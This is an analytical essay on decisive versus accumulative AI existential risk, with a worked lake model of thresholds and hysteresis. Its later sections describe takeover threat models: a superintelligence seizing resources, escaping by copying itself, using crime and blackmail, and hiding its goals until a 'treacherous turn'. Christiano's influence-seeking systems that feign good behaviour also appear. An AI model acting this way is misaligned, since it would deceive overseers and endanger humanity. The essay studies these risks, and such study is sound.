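# Decisive and accumulative AI existential risk, and the systems theory behind the accumulative view

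## The two hypotheses and where they came from

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction, or leave people alive but permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Writers who take this risk seriously disagree about how it would happen. In the older and better-known view, a single system far more capable than any human escapes control and quickly causes the catastrophe. In a rival view, many smaller harms from less powerful AI, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and financial instability, weaken society over years until a shock causes a collapse from which it never recovers. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) named the first view "decisive" and the second "accumulative" in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*.

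Both hypotheses end in an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. The idea goes back to *Existential Risks* (2002), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted a risk as existential if the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In a 2019 talk on his book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, described three forms of existential catastrophe: extinction; a world in ruins, where civilization has collapsed and can never be rebuilt; and a world in chains, where a totalitarian regime rules everyone and keeps itself in power indefinitely.

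These outcomes are all permanent, but they can happen at any speed. A collapse qualifies whether it takes an afternoon or eighty years, as long as humanity never recovers. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons, and even a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade, as "endurable" risks because humanity could eventually recover from them. An existential catastrophe can therefore be slow, but a long decline, however terrible, counts as one only if something also rules out recovery.

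The **decisive hypothesis** is the view that AI existential risk lies in abrupt, large-scale events caused by a superintelligent system, meaning one that surpasses humans at achieving objectives. The standard illustration is the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment Bostrom published in 2003, in which somebody gives a superintelligent system the goal of making as many paper clips as possible. People are an obstacle to that goal because they might switch the system off, and their bodies contain atoms that could become paper clips. A future with many paper clips and no humans would therefore serve the goal best. The system could bring this about without malice if its goal were badly chosen and it were too powerful for anyone to stop.

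The **accumulative hypothesis** is the view that smaller AI-driven disruptions build up and weaken society until a trigger causes unrecoverable collapse. In Kasirzadeh's illustration, after years of convincing fake videos and targeted propaganda, people no longer trust the media or their institutions. Trading algorithms make markets more volatile, and criminals use AI to break into household devices and then into infrastructure. None of this threatens humanity's survival. Then a cyberattack triggers the collapse by blacking out parts of three continents at once. A stable society might restore the power and recover, but because of the earlier damage, markets crash, riots spread, governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

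It is unclear whether anyone held the decisive hypothesis in quite this form. As evidence that someone did, Kasirzadeh quotes a passage in which Ord reserves the word "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event" and excludes a combination of events that is bad in sum. The passage is weaker evidence than it seems, because an event can settle humanity's fate without having abrupt causes. The blackout in the accumulative story is itself a single, irreversible event, and Ord's world in chains could take decades to build. The decisive hypothesis is probably better understood as a strong emphasis in the literature on superintelligence than as a thesis that Bostrom or Ord endorsed. Kasirzadeh partly concedes this, saying that a growing number of existential risk scholars do not share the decisive view.

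### Slow routes before 2024

Bostrom's 2002 paper already contained a slow kind of catastrophe. He sorted existential risks into four classes:

| Class | What happens |
|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a relatively sudden disaster |
| Crunch | Human life continues, but humanity never gets to develop into "posthumanity" |
| Shriek | Humanity reaches some form of posthumanity, but only a narrow sliver of what was possible and desirable |
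| Whimper | A posthuman civilization arises, then gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything we value |

Bostrom used "posthumanity" to mean, roughly, a later stage at which technology has taken people far beyond their present abilities. The whimper is the class with "gradually" in its definition, but it is a poor candidate for the ancestor of the accumulative hypothesis because it can only happen to a civilization that has already survived the dangers of the present era. Bostrom's two main examples were evolution slowly eroding our core values and humanity losing a long war to extraterrestrials.

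If AI wore down a society until it collapsed permanently, Bostrom's 2002 scheme would class the outcome as a crunch, or as a bang if everyone died. Bostrom worried that survivors of a collapse might never regain modern technology because the easily reached coal, oil and minerals would already be gone. But he thought a crunch much less probable than a bang and advised against letting it dominate anyone's thinking. The AI dangers he listed were decisive ones, with a badly programmed superintelligence among the bangs and a flawed one among the shrieks. The scheme therefore had a place for the accumulative outcome, but it did not explain how many modest AI harms could lead there.

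*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is a much closer precursor. Christiano rejected the stereotype of a malicious system that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone, and offered a two-part story instead.

The first part starts from the fact that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure over short periods and badly for other goals. Reported crime, for example, is much easier to measure than crime prevented. As machine learning makes the pursuit of measurable goals far more effective, Christiano expected the measures to diverge from the things they stand for. Police forces would reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures, and companies would raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. People would really get richer for a while, and there might never be a moment when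 everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". Unlike Bostrom's whimper, it begins in a society much like the present one.

In the second part, training produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake. They behave well as long as that is useful to them. Meanwhile, society hands over more and more of its work to machines, until it could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. Christiano thought the catastrophe would probably come during a period of heightened vulnerability, such as a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The shock causes a few systems to fail, their failure makes the shock worse, and more systems fail.

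Christiano was therefore describing nearly the same trigger as Kasirzadeh, including the cyberattack, almost five years earlier. An important difference is that in Christiano's scenario nobody recovers because the influence-seeking systems are still there afterwards and are too sophisticated to get rid of. He called this the key difference between his scenario and a normal accident or war. Kasirzadeh's blackout leaves no such adversary behind, so the collapse must be permanent for some other reason.

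Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, dropped the assumption of advanced AI altogether. They took from Ord the idea of an existential risk factor, a situation that may not be an existential catastrophe in itself but makes one more likely or leaves people less able to respond. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might push them towards nuclear or biological weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued that AI already in use, or clearly on its way, could be such a factor because it shifts power among states, companies and citizens and changes what information people receive.

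From there they traced causal chains to dangers on the established lists. In one, social media algorithms spread misinformation, the public loses trust in its institutions, fewer people accept quarantine or vaccination, and the next pandemic is worse. In another, an AI arms race raises tension between nuclear powers and makes a first strike more likely. The same race gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety, which is a serious danger if one of them is building a system with human-level general intelligence.

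In nearly all of these causal chains, the final disaster is a familiar one, and AI only makes it more likely. The exception is AI surveillance, which could help a repressive regime last forever and so lead directly to Ord's "world in chains". Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make a reasonable case that such paths exist, but they did not estimate how much more likely AI makes these disasters, and they deliberately left out most of AI's benefits. Their paper therefore gives no grounds for thinking that AI raises existential risk on balance.

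### Kasirzadeh's paper and the dispute it entered

Kasirzadeh posted the first version of the paper online on 15 January 2024 and revised it in February 2024 and January 2025. The journal *Philosophical Studies* published *Two types of AI existential risk* on 30 March 2025. Christiano, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had already written about the slow route, but Kasirzadeh set out the two hypotheses in matching terms and described both in the language of systems theory. Kasirzadeh also went beyond the idea of a risk factor by claiming that the social harms of AI could themselves compound into an existential catastrophe.

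The timing helps to explain the interest. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Some of the field's best-known researchers signed it. In June *Nature* responded with an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who had left Google to speak openly about the danger, told CNN that his concerns "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher on AI ethics, and that hers were not "existentially serious". Many people on both sides assumed that extinction risk and the present harms of AI were separate subjects competing for the same attention.

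In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema* that year, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues called for a focus on present harms. They considered extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely, with many points along the way at which people could step in. Because governments can pass only so many laws and researchers can study only so many problems, they argued, making extinction a global priority would take effort away from existing harms such as mass surveillance, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers. The remedies might also conflict. Someone who fears a runaway system might support a ban on the open release of AI models, but the ban could reduce transparency and help monopolies. Richards and colleagues did not want research on existential risk to stop, but they objected to making that risk a global priority.

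This "distraction argument" depends on the two kinds of work being largely separate, so that money or attention given to one is lost to the other. The philosopher Huw Price questioned that in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), replying to the *Nature* editorial by asking why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. He pointed to a practical connection, which is that responsible regulation has to deal with both. The accumulative hypothesis offers a much stronger, causal connection. If disinformation and insecure infrastructure are early steps toward collapse, anyone who works on them is already working on existential risk, and some of the supposed competition disappears.

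Kasirzadeh traces the split to two sources. First, research on existential risk developed around models of a single agent pursuing a reward, while research on social harms took a much broader view. Second, many leading voices on extinction hold worldviews, such as effective altruism and longtermism (roughly, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions), that some researchers of social harms find irrelevant or objectionable. An argument about causes can do little to resolve this difference in worldviews.

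Still, each side had something to gain from a link. People who worry about extinction would get something to observe now, and a warning that a safety programme devoted entirely to superintelligence could miss a second route to the same end. People who work on social harms would get a claim on the money and concern that talk of extinction attracts, though not all of them need the link. Richards and colleagues wrote that a breakdown of democracy or of the social fabric might not be existential but was "certainly bad enough", and on that view it would be odd to delay action until there is proof that such harms could end civilization. The link alone also does not settle how to divide a budget, because someone who worries about extinction could accept that the slow route exists and still believe that most of the danger comes from superintelligence.

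The debate has since moved into academic journals. In a 2025 article, *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Kate Vredenburgh drew on Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that a model of AI risk by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne was too simple because it left out some ways an existential threat could arise. In *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, Swoboda and colleagues (2026) complained that scepticism about existential risk had received little rigorous treatment, and they reconstructed and assessed three arguments, including the distraction argument.

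Whether the accumulative hypothesis can bring the two camps together depends on whether it is true, which can be checked only if the hypothesis is definite enough. In the abstract of the paper, Kasirzadeh compares the process to the proverbial frog in slowly heating water, and in the same sentence writes of undermined resilience and irreversible collapse. The frog is an image, but resilience and irreversibility, like feedback loops and thresholds, have definitions in the study of complex systems. A writer who uses the terms in that sense needs to specify which changes reinforce which, at what point society can no longer recover, and what would prevent a return even after the pressure had gone. Kasirzadeh left the values of the thresholds to other work and called for computer simulations to develop the rest. It remains to be seen whether anyone can supply these details, or whether the loops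 and thresholds are only a figurative way of saying that things might slowly get worse and then collapse.

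## What feedback, thresholds and irreversibility mean in systems theory

Lakes that take in too much fertilizer and sewage can suddenly turn from clear to green. Phosphorus from this pollution feeds algae, which cloud the water and kill the plants on the bottom by blocking their light. Some lakes then stay green for years after pollution has been cut to levels that previously did no visible harm. Feedback, thresholds and irreversibility have exact meanings in mathematical models of these lakes, the simplest of which is a single equation.

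The model goes back to Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock's *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change* (1999), eutrophication being the over-enrichment of water with nutrients. Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, wrote it in this form:

dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

Here x is the amount of phosphorus in the water and its algae, and dx/dt is how fast that amount changes. The inflow from farms and sewers is a. The lake loses bx as phosphorus sinks to the bottom or flows out, and the last term is phosphorus that returns to the water from the sediment. Mäler and colleagues chose units in which this recycling never exceeds 1 and equals 0.5 at x = 1. In those units b measures removal relative to recycling, so a lake has a low b if it loses phosphorus slowly or if its sediment releases a lot.

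The pollution x is the model's only **state variable**, a quantity that describes the condition of a system at a given time. The inflow a is a **control parameter**, a slowly changing condition, such as outside pressure, that determines which states of a system are stable. The distinction is partly the modeller's choice, as Paige, Patterson and Hastings (2026) point out in *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems*. A more detailed lake model might treat the phosphorus in the sediment as a second state variable that changes slowly.

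**Balancing feedback** is a causal loop in which a change sets off a response that reduces it. Removal works this way, because a lake with more phosphorus also loses more. **Reinforcing feedback** is a causal loop in which a change leads to more change in the same direction. In the model, it comes from recycling. Sediment releases little phosphorus into clear water and much more as pollution rises, until the release levels off near its maximum.

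A reinforcing loop can include negative links, in which an increase in one thing reduces another. In shallow lakes, as Scheffer (2001) explained in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes*, murky water keeps plants from growing, and plants keep water clear by holding down the sediment. If the water gets murkier, plants decline, which makes the water murkier still. *Finding the positive feedback loops underlying multi-stationarity* gives the general rule that a loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of negative links.

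A **stable state** of the lake is a pollution level at which gains and losses cancel and to which the lake returns after a small disturbance. Gains and losses can also cancel at an unstable level, where the lake is like a ball balanced on top of a hill. Even the slightest rise or fall in pollution from that level continues in the same direction.

### How strong the loop has to be

When a storm washes a little extra phosphorus into a lake in a steady state, recycling and removal both speed up. The lake returns to its old state if removal speeds up more. Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, describe such competing effects by their "loop gain", the further change that one unit of change produces after one trip around the loop. A disturbance grows by itself if the gain is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. In the lake, the gain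 is the extra recycling caused by one more unit of phosphorus, divided by b.

Recycling responds most strongly at x = 0.58, where one more unit of phosphorus adds about 0.65 units of recycling (exactly 3√3/8). If b is larger than that, the gain stays below 1 at every level of pollution. The lake then has only one stable state for each inflow, so there is no threshold.

The loop still amplifies changes in inflow. With b = 0.7, raising the inflow by about a fifth, from 0.14 to 0.17, roughly doubles the pollution, from 0.38 to 0.80. Where the response is steepest, a small change in inflow changes the pollution almost fourteen times as much as it would without recycling. But if the inflow goes back to 0.14, the pollution goes back to 0.38 along the same path.

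With b = 0.55 the lake behaves quite differently. To find its steady levels, set dx/dt to zero and solve for the inflow:

a = 0.55x − x²/(1 + x²)

As the pollution level x rises from zero, the inflow needed to hold the lake at that level climbs to 0.083 at x = 0.34, falls to 0.047 at x = 0.90, then climbs again. Any inflow between 0.047 and 0.083 can therefore hold the lake at three different levels of pollution. The lowest is a stable clear state, the highest is a stable polluted state, and the middle one is unstable.

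As the inflow rises slowly from zero, the lake gets slightly dirtier but stays clear until the inflow passes 0.083. There the clear state and the unstable level meet and both disappear, which mathematicians call a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation. This inflow is the **threshold**, the value of a control parameter at which a system's present state stops being stable. Only the polluted state is left, so x climbs from 0.34 to about 1.28.

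Cutting the inflow back to 0.082 does not reverse the shift, because the polluted state is stable there too. It remains stable until the inflow falls to 0.047, where it disappears in a second fold and x drops from 0.90 to 0.11. This is **hysteresis**, which means that undoing a shift requires lowering the pressure well below the level that caused it. Here the inflow must fall 43 percent below the threshold. Between these two levels, two lakes with the same inflow can be in different states because only one was polluted in the past.

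With b = 0.4, the clear state disappears at a lower inflow, about 0.042, and x climbs from 0.22 to about 2.16. Stopping the inflow only brings x down to 2. At that level the lake removes 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 units of phosphorus per unit of time and the sediment returns 4/5 = 0.8, so recycling alone keeps the lake polluted. The equation still has a second fold, but it lies at an inflow of about −0.11, and inflow cannot be negative. This is **irreversibility**, which means that removing the pressure entirely does not bring the old state back.

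Irreversibility begins at b = 0.5. With no inflow, a polluted lake can stay as it is only if removal equals recycling, which requires b(1 + x²) = x. That equation has a solution only if b is 0.5 or less. The single number b thus decides whether the lake has a threshold and whether it can come back:

| Removal rate b | Lake tips when a passes | Lake recovers when a falls below | Cut needed from the threshold |
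|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | No threshold | No threshold | None |
| 0.6 | 0.102 | 0.090 | 12% |
| 0.55 | 0.083 | 0.047 | 43% |
| 0.4 | 0.042 | Never | No cut is enough |

Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock sorted polluted lakes into the same three classes, which they called reversible, hysteretic and irreversible. A lake was irreversible in their sense if reducing the phosphorus input alone could not restore it, though other measures might. Mäler and colleagues mention one such measure, releasing a certain type of fish, which would change b itself. If that raised b from 0.4 to 0.55 and the inflow stayed below 0.047, the lake would clear.

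There can also be time to act after a system crosses a threshold. With b = 0.4 and no inflow, the unstable level is x = 0.5, which *Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques* calls the critical phosphorus threshold. Suppose the inflow has passed 0.042 and the lake is getting dirtier. The lake will still recover if the inflow stops completely before x reaches 0.5, but not if it stops later.

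### Why a feedback loop is not enough

All four lakes in the table have the same reinforcing loop, but one has no threshold and only one is irreversible. A feedback loop therefore does not imply either a threshold or irreversibility.

This also applies to systems other than lakes. Paige and colleagues treat reinforcing feedback as necessary for a system to have several stable states under the same conditions, but it is not sufficient. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) say more carefully that such states can arise from positive feedback "under some conditions". Global Tipping Points' *Key concepts* (2023) estimates that only a small subset of reinforcing loops can become strong enough to keep a change going by themselves.

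Whether a positive feedback loop creates a threshold depends on the loop's shape as well as its strength. Wilhelm (2009), in *The smallest chemical reaction system with bistability*, looked for the smallest set of chemical reactions with two stable states. Besides positive feedback, the system needed a reaction that filters out small stimuli, so that the "off" state can be stable, and another that prevents an explosion. The lake's recycling curve has both features because it is nearly flat at low pollution and flat again at high pollution. If recycling instead rose fastest at the start and then slowed, as in one variant that *Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes (2021)* describes, the lake would have only one steady state at any inflow. Similarly, a social scientist who reports that distrust breeds more distrust has found a possible feedback loop, but whether it has a threshold depends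 on how strongly distrust breeds distrust at each level and on what counteracts it.

Researchers dispute how well the model fits real lakes. *Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes* uses a much more detailed model, with loads in real units. It puts the tipping point at 3.7 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre per day and recovery at 1.3, so recovery would require a cut of about 65 percent. Some field cases are suggestive too. In a summary for the Resilience Alliance, a research network, Jacqui Meyers describes a Minnesota lake where a treatment plant built in 1973 cut the outside phosphorus supply by 80 percent. By 1981 the lake had still not recovered, because phosphorus kept coming out of the sediment.

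The lake's failure to recover in eight years could mean hysteresis, irreversibility or slow recovery. Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *To tip or not to tip*, stress how easy it is to confuse these. Even a system with no threshold can appear to show hysteresis if it has inertia and the pressure changes faster than it can respond. Paige and colleagues report that some researchers attribute sudden changes in lakes to temporary dynamics or outside disturbances, while others attribute them to true alternative states. The clearest evidence would come from an experiment that held conditions constant, started the same system at different levels, and found that it settled in different states. Such an experiment is rarely possible with a whole lake and impossible with a civilization.

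### Resilience, and why the same shock can do more harm later

**Resilience** is the size of the shock a system can absorb and still return to its earlier state. In the lake it is the distance between the clear state and the unstable level above it. With b = 0.55, that distance shrinks quickly as the inflow approaches the threshold of 0.083:

| Inflow a | Clear state | Unstable level | Polluted state | Resilience of the clear state |
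|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 1.26 | 0.17 |

Between the first row and the last, pollution in the water rises by 0.15 units, but the lake loses three quarters of its resilience, so someone who measured only the pollution would miss most of the danger. If a storm adds 0.3 units of phosphorus when the inflow is 0.07, the lake clears again. At an inflow of 0.08, the same storm turns the lake green, and it stays green until somebody cuts the inflow by more than 40 percent.

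Engineers and ecologists sometimes use "resilience" to mean the speed of recovery instead, and the two measures can rank states differently. *Balls, cups, and quasi-potentials (2015)* analyses a lake with a steeper recycling curve, a clear state at 0.537, a polluted state at 1.491, and an unstable level at 0.971. The clear state recovers faster from small disturbances, but a shock of 0.43 is enough to push the lake out of it, compared with 0.52 for the polluted state. Quick recovery from small shocks is therefore weak evidence that a society could survive a large one.

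Kasirzadeh's story of the blackout combines slow weakening with a sudden shock. Carpenter, Brock and Hanson (1999) found a similar pattern in *Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management*, where they simulated a lake and the people who pollute it. Phosphorus built up slowly in the sediment, and then a large random inflow set off an outbreak of severe pollution. Changing the simulated market or election rules could alter how often the outbreaks came, but not prevent them.

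But the outbreaks in those simulations ended. People bought better information or elected stricter managers, pollution fell, and the cycle eventually began again. Carpenter, Brock and Hanson called their models metaphorical, meant to illustrate general patterns and start discussion, so the models are not a guide to how a real society would respond. They do show that slow accumulation followed by a trigger is compatible with repeated recovery, so the accumulative hypothesis needs an additional reason why the last collapse would not be followed by recovery.

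### Three things called tipping points

The phrase "tipping point" is older and less precise than the mathematics. In *What Do You Mean, 'Tipping Point'?*, van Nes, Arani and colleagues (2016) traced it to studies of racial segregation and preferred to keep its broad meaning of runaway change beyond some threshold. That meaning is convenient in conversation, but it covers at least three mechanisms that need different evidence: a fold, a shock, and a cascade through a network.

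In a fold, slow pressure removes the stable state itself, as when the inflow passes 0.083. The collapse may not follow at once. With b = 0.55 and an inflow of 0.085, which is already above the threshold, pollution near x = 0.34 rises by less than 0.002 per unit of time. If the inflow drops to 0.07 before x reaches 0.55, the lake returns to its clear state. Börner and Dijkstra insist on distinguishing the threshold from the tipping event, because a system can cross a threshold briefly without tipping, or tip long after crossing it.

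A shock can also push a system out of a state that is still stable. At an inflow of 0.07 the clear state is stable, but a spill of 0.4 units would carry the lake past the unstable level, and it would then become polluted on its own, even though the inflow never crossed its threshold. Beisner (2003) traced part of ecologists' disagreement about evidence to the fact that some study shocks in a fixed environment and others study what happens when the environment changes.

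Several small shocks can together push a system past a threshold that none of them would cross alone. *Quantifying resilience to recurrent ecosystem disturbances using flow-kick dynamics (2018)* describes a lake with a clear state at 50 hectograms of phosphorus, an unstable threshold at 100, and a polluted state at 145. A pulse of 30 hectograms raises the clear lake to 80, from which it would recover. A second pulse of 30 pushes it past 100 if it arrives before the lake has shed 10 hectograms of the first. The outcome depends on the size of the pulses and the time between them. This is a second way for modest harms to accumulate, and it requires no slow change in the underlying conditions, but the harms don't accumulate if society recovers faster than they arrive.

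A **cascade** is a chain of failures in which each failure causes others in connected parts. It therefore needs more than one part, such as a chain of lakes. Suppose each lake has b = 0.55 and receives its own inflow plus 2 percent of the pollution level of the lake upstream. The second lake's own inflow is 0.06. While the first lake is still clear, the second receives at most 0.067 in total, which is safe. When the first lake tips, the total rises to about 0.086 and the second lake tips as well. A third lake with its own inflow of 0.05 would then receive about 0.076, and the cascade would stop there.

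Damage from a cascade can persist after its cause is removed. Cleaning up the first lake would not restore the second. Its own inflow of 0.06 is enough to keep it polluted, because it would recover only if that inflow fell below 0.047.

How far a cascade spreads depends on how alike the parts are. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a bundle of fibres that share a load. Each fibre has its own breaking point, and when one breaks, the others must carry its share. If all the fibres are equally strong, the first few breaks can bring down the whole bundle without warning. If their strengths vary widely, the stronger fibres take up the load, damage accumulates gradually, and there is no single catastrophic threshold. With moderate variation, the cascades grow larger as the final collapse approaches. Showing that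 markets, power grids and governments are connected therefore does not establish that a failure in one would bring down the rest, though networks that depend on each other can be especially fragile.

These mechanisms can work together, and Abrams and colleagues add another, in which conditions change too fast for a system to keep up even though its stable state never disappears. Still, anyone who predicts a collapse should specify which mechanism they mean. If they predict a fold, they need evidence that slow pressure is approaching a critical value. Recovery from small disturbances may slow down before a fold. If they predict a collapse from a shock, they need to show that plausible disasters exceed society's resilience. For a cascade, they need to show how the parts are connected and how much spare capacity each one has.

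### A five-item test

Abrams and colleagues propose four questions about any supposed tipping point: which feedbacks drive it, what evidence there is for a threshold, how persistent the change is, and what values are at stake. Some familiar examples do not qualify as tipping points. The spread of smartphones had reinforcing feedback and was hard to reverse, but it lacked a sharp threshold. The loss of Arctic sea ice has reinforcing feedback but may lack both a sharp threshold and persistence.

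Not everyone wants so strict a standard. Börner and Dijkstra, for example, count some reversible changes as tipping, and for climate science that may be sensible. An existential catastrophe, however, is permanent by definition. Even hysteresis falls short of that, because it only makes recovery expensive. A claim that AI could cause such a catastrophe through feedback and thresholds should therefore supply five things:

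1. It names its state variables and says how to measure them. "Trust in institutions" could be one, if somebody specifies whose trust, in which institutions, on what scale.
2. It gives each link between them a sign and at least a rough size. The balancing links have to be there too, because the gain of a loop depends on them.
3. It states a threshold condition, such as b < 0.65 together with an inflow above a certain value. For a shock or a cascade, the condition is the size of shock or the kind of connection that would be enough.
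4. It gives a reason for no return. The reason has to cover everything the survivors could do, including the social equivalents of releasing fish into the lake.
5. It names an observation that would count against it. If both rising and falling trust would fit the claim, then neither is evidence for it.

At this stage, a range is enough in place of exact numbers, and so is a convincing argument that the gain of some loop is above 1. A claim that fails the test may still be true, but there is little to check until someone supplies what is missing.

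A model of a social process can meet much of this standard. Omelchenko (2026), in *Below-threshold Bistability and Implementation Lag in a Simplex Model*, divides voters into left-radical, right-radical, centrist and alienated groups, with equations for how people move between them. Each rate has a plausible measure, such as the yearly rise in habitual non-voters. Omelchenko derives a threshold below which a small radical movement dies out, and proves that a large one can persist below the same threshold because it keeps drawing support from alienated voters. Restoring the old conditions would then prevent new radicalization but would not reverse it once established. Omelchenko did not fit the rates to data from any country, so the model gives the direction of effects but not their size, and does not yet predict anything about a particular election. It is still specific enough that data could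 show it to be wrong.

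## The case for the decisive view

The decisive view starts from two claims about goals, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky first explored informally and Nick Bostrom later made systematic. The first, the **orthogonality thesis**, is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A system might be superb at planning and still have making paper clips as its only goal. The thesis concerns what is possible, so it gives no reason to expect bad goals. But it undercuts the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and therefore do it.

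**Instrumental convergence** is the claim that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help achieve almost any goal. Kasirzadeh cites an example that a standard textbook credits to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. An advanced system is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers that can help. The example depends on the system pursuing its goal without limit. A system that kept to a fixed budget, or aimed to stay under human control, would have much less reason to seize resources. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Toby Ord all doubt that developers know how to build in such limits reliably. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century at about one in ten.

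The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022) object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine that surpassed people at everything would have general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to question their own goals. But they argue that orthogonality is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of achieving whatever goals a system already has. A defender can reply that instrumental skill is dangerous enough. A system that plans, persuades and invents better than any human could defeat us without questioning its goal, and a system that did question its goal might keep it.

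Dangerous goals matter much less if somebody can stop the system. Bostrom therefore added the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough to take over the world. Whether the leader gets one depends on how fast capability grows. If one project is three months ahead of its nearest rival and capability doubles every year, the leader is about 19 percent more capable. If capability doubles every week, three months is thirteen doublings, and the leader is about 8,000 times more capable. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes Bostrom's definition of a fast takeoff, which takes "minutes, hours, or days", and Yudkowsky's premise that self-improvement past a critical point reaches superintelligence in "weeks or less".

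The system would still have to turn a lead in software into power over the physical world. Yudkowsky imagined one that designs proteins, emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and pays somebody to mix the results or tricks them into doing it. The mixed results become the first parts of a new manufacturing technology. Ord's version depends less on new science. His system copies itself across the internet, gets money through crime, and acts through people it has persuaded, bribed or blackmailed.

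The argument that there would be no gradual warning follows from instrumental convergence. If a system understood that people would correct or delete it for showing its real goal, it would behave well while it was weak. A safe system would also behave well, so observers could learn little from good behaviour. Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when such a system stops pretending.

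This argument is weakest for the period before a system becomes good at deception. Between harmless programs and one that can fool everybody, there should be systems that try to hide something or gain power and fail. Bostrom imagined people treating early accidents as the faults of immature technology, fixing them, and taking the improving record as proof of safety. That is believable, but the claim that warnings might well come and people might misread them is weaker than the claim that there would be no warnings.

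### Kasirzadeh's reconstruction

Kasirzadeh restates this route in systems terms, with three assumptions: a single misaligned superintelligence causes the disturbance, modern infrastructure is so connected that the disturbance can reach every important subsystem, and dependencies run mostly one way, so society cannot correct itself. For example, a system that acquires computing power becomes more capable and uses that capability to acquire more computing power, leaving people less able to intervene each time. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with predators, whose numbers fall when prey becomes scarce.

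Attributing decisive risk to a single source is fair to the scenarios that Bostrom and Yudkowsky emphasized, but the claim about the system's reach is stronger than those scenarios require. The system in Yudkowsky's scenario uses a few laboratories and one accomplice, and a system that released an engineered pandemic would not need to control the financial markets.

The claim about feedback is the least fair of the three. Kasirzadeh describes a reinforcing loop with no effective balancing loop, which sounds like a bare assumption about society. Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect people to resist if they can, but argue that resistance would fail because the system would be too far ahead and would have hidden its intentions. The reconstruction leaves out both reasons. Rejecting the decisive view requires answering them, not just pointing out that societies usually push back.

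Kasirzadeh bases the claim that the decisive view requires abruptness on Ord's phrase "a single decisive event", from page 20 of *The Precipice*. Ord adds that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history", the point where we failed. Such a moment can have slow causes, just as a patient who dies at a particular moment may have been ill for years. Kasirzadeh also quotes Ord describing climate change, which Ord treats as a threat to humanity, as "a gradual, continuous process". Ord's case about AI, however, centres on a takeover.

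### When growth runs away

A decisive lead depends on how fast a system could improve. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote the rate as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply all the effort. Once the system can do AI research, it adds to that effort, and it adds more as it improves, which creates a reinforcing loop.

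The loop does not guarantee runaway growth, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose that the system does all the research, so that optimization power is proportional to its intelligence I, and that recalcitrance is proportional to I^p. The number p then measures how quickly the problem gets harder. In units where intelligence starts at 1 and initially rises by 1 per year, the formula becomes:

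dI/dt = I^(1 − p)

| p | When intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | Intelligence after 3 years | Intelligence after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Halves | Infinite after 1 year | Infinite after 1 year |
| 0 | Stays the same | 20 | 22,000 |
| 0.5 | Rises by 41% | 6.3 | 36 |
| 1 | Doubles | 4 | 11 |
| 2 | Quadruples | 2.6 | 4.6 |

Growth speeds up whenever p is below 1, but it is exponential only when p is 0. If p is below 0, the equation gives infinite intelligence in a finite time, so in practice some physical limit would take over first. If p is above 1, progress slows down even though the system does all its own research and keeps getting better at it.

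Nobody knows the value of p, partly because intelligence has no agreed unit. p depends on the scale used, so the same history could look exponential on one test and steady on another. It is also hard to separate effort, the top of the fraction, from difficulty, the bottom. If the rate of progress doubles, researchers may have put in twice the effort or the problem may have become half as hard, and the formula fits either explanation.

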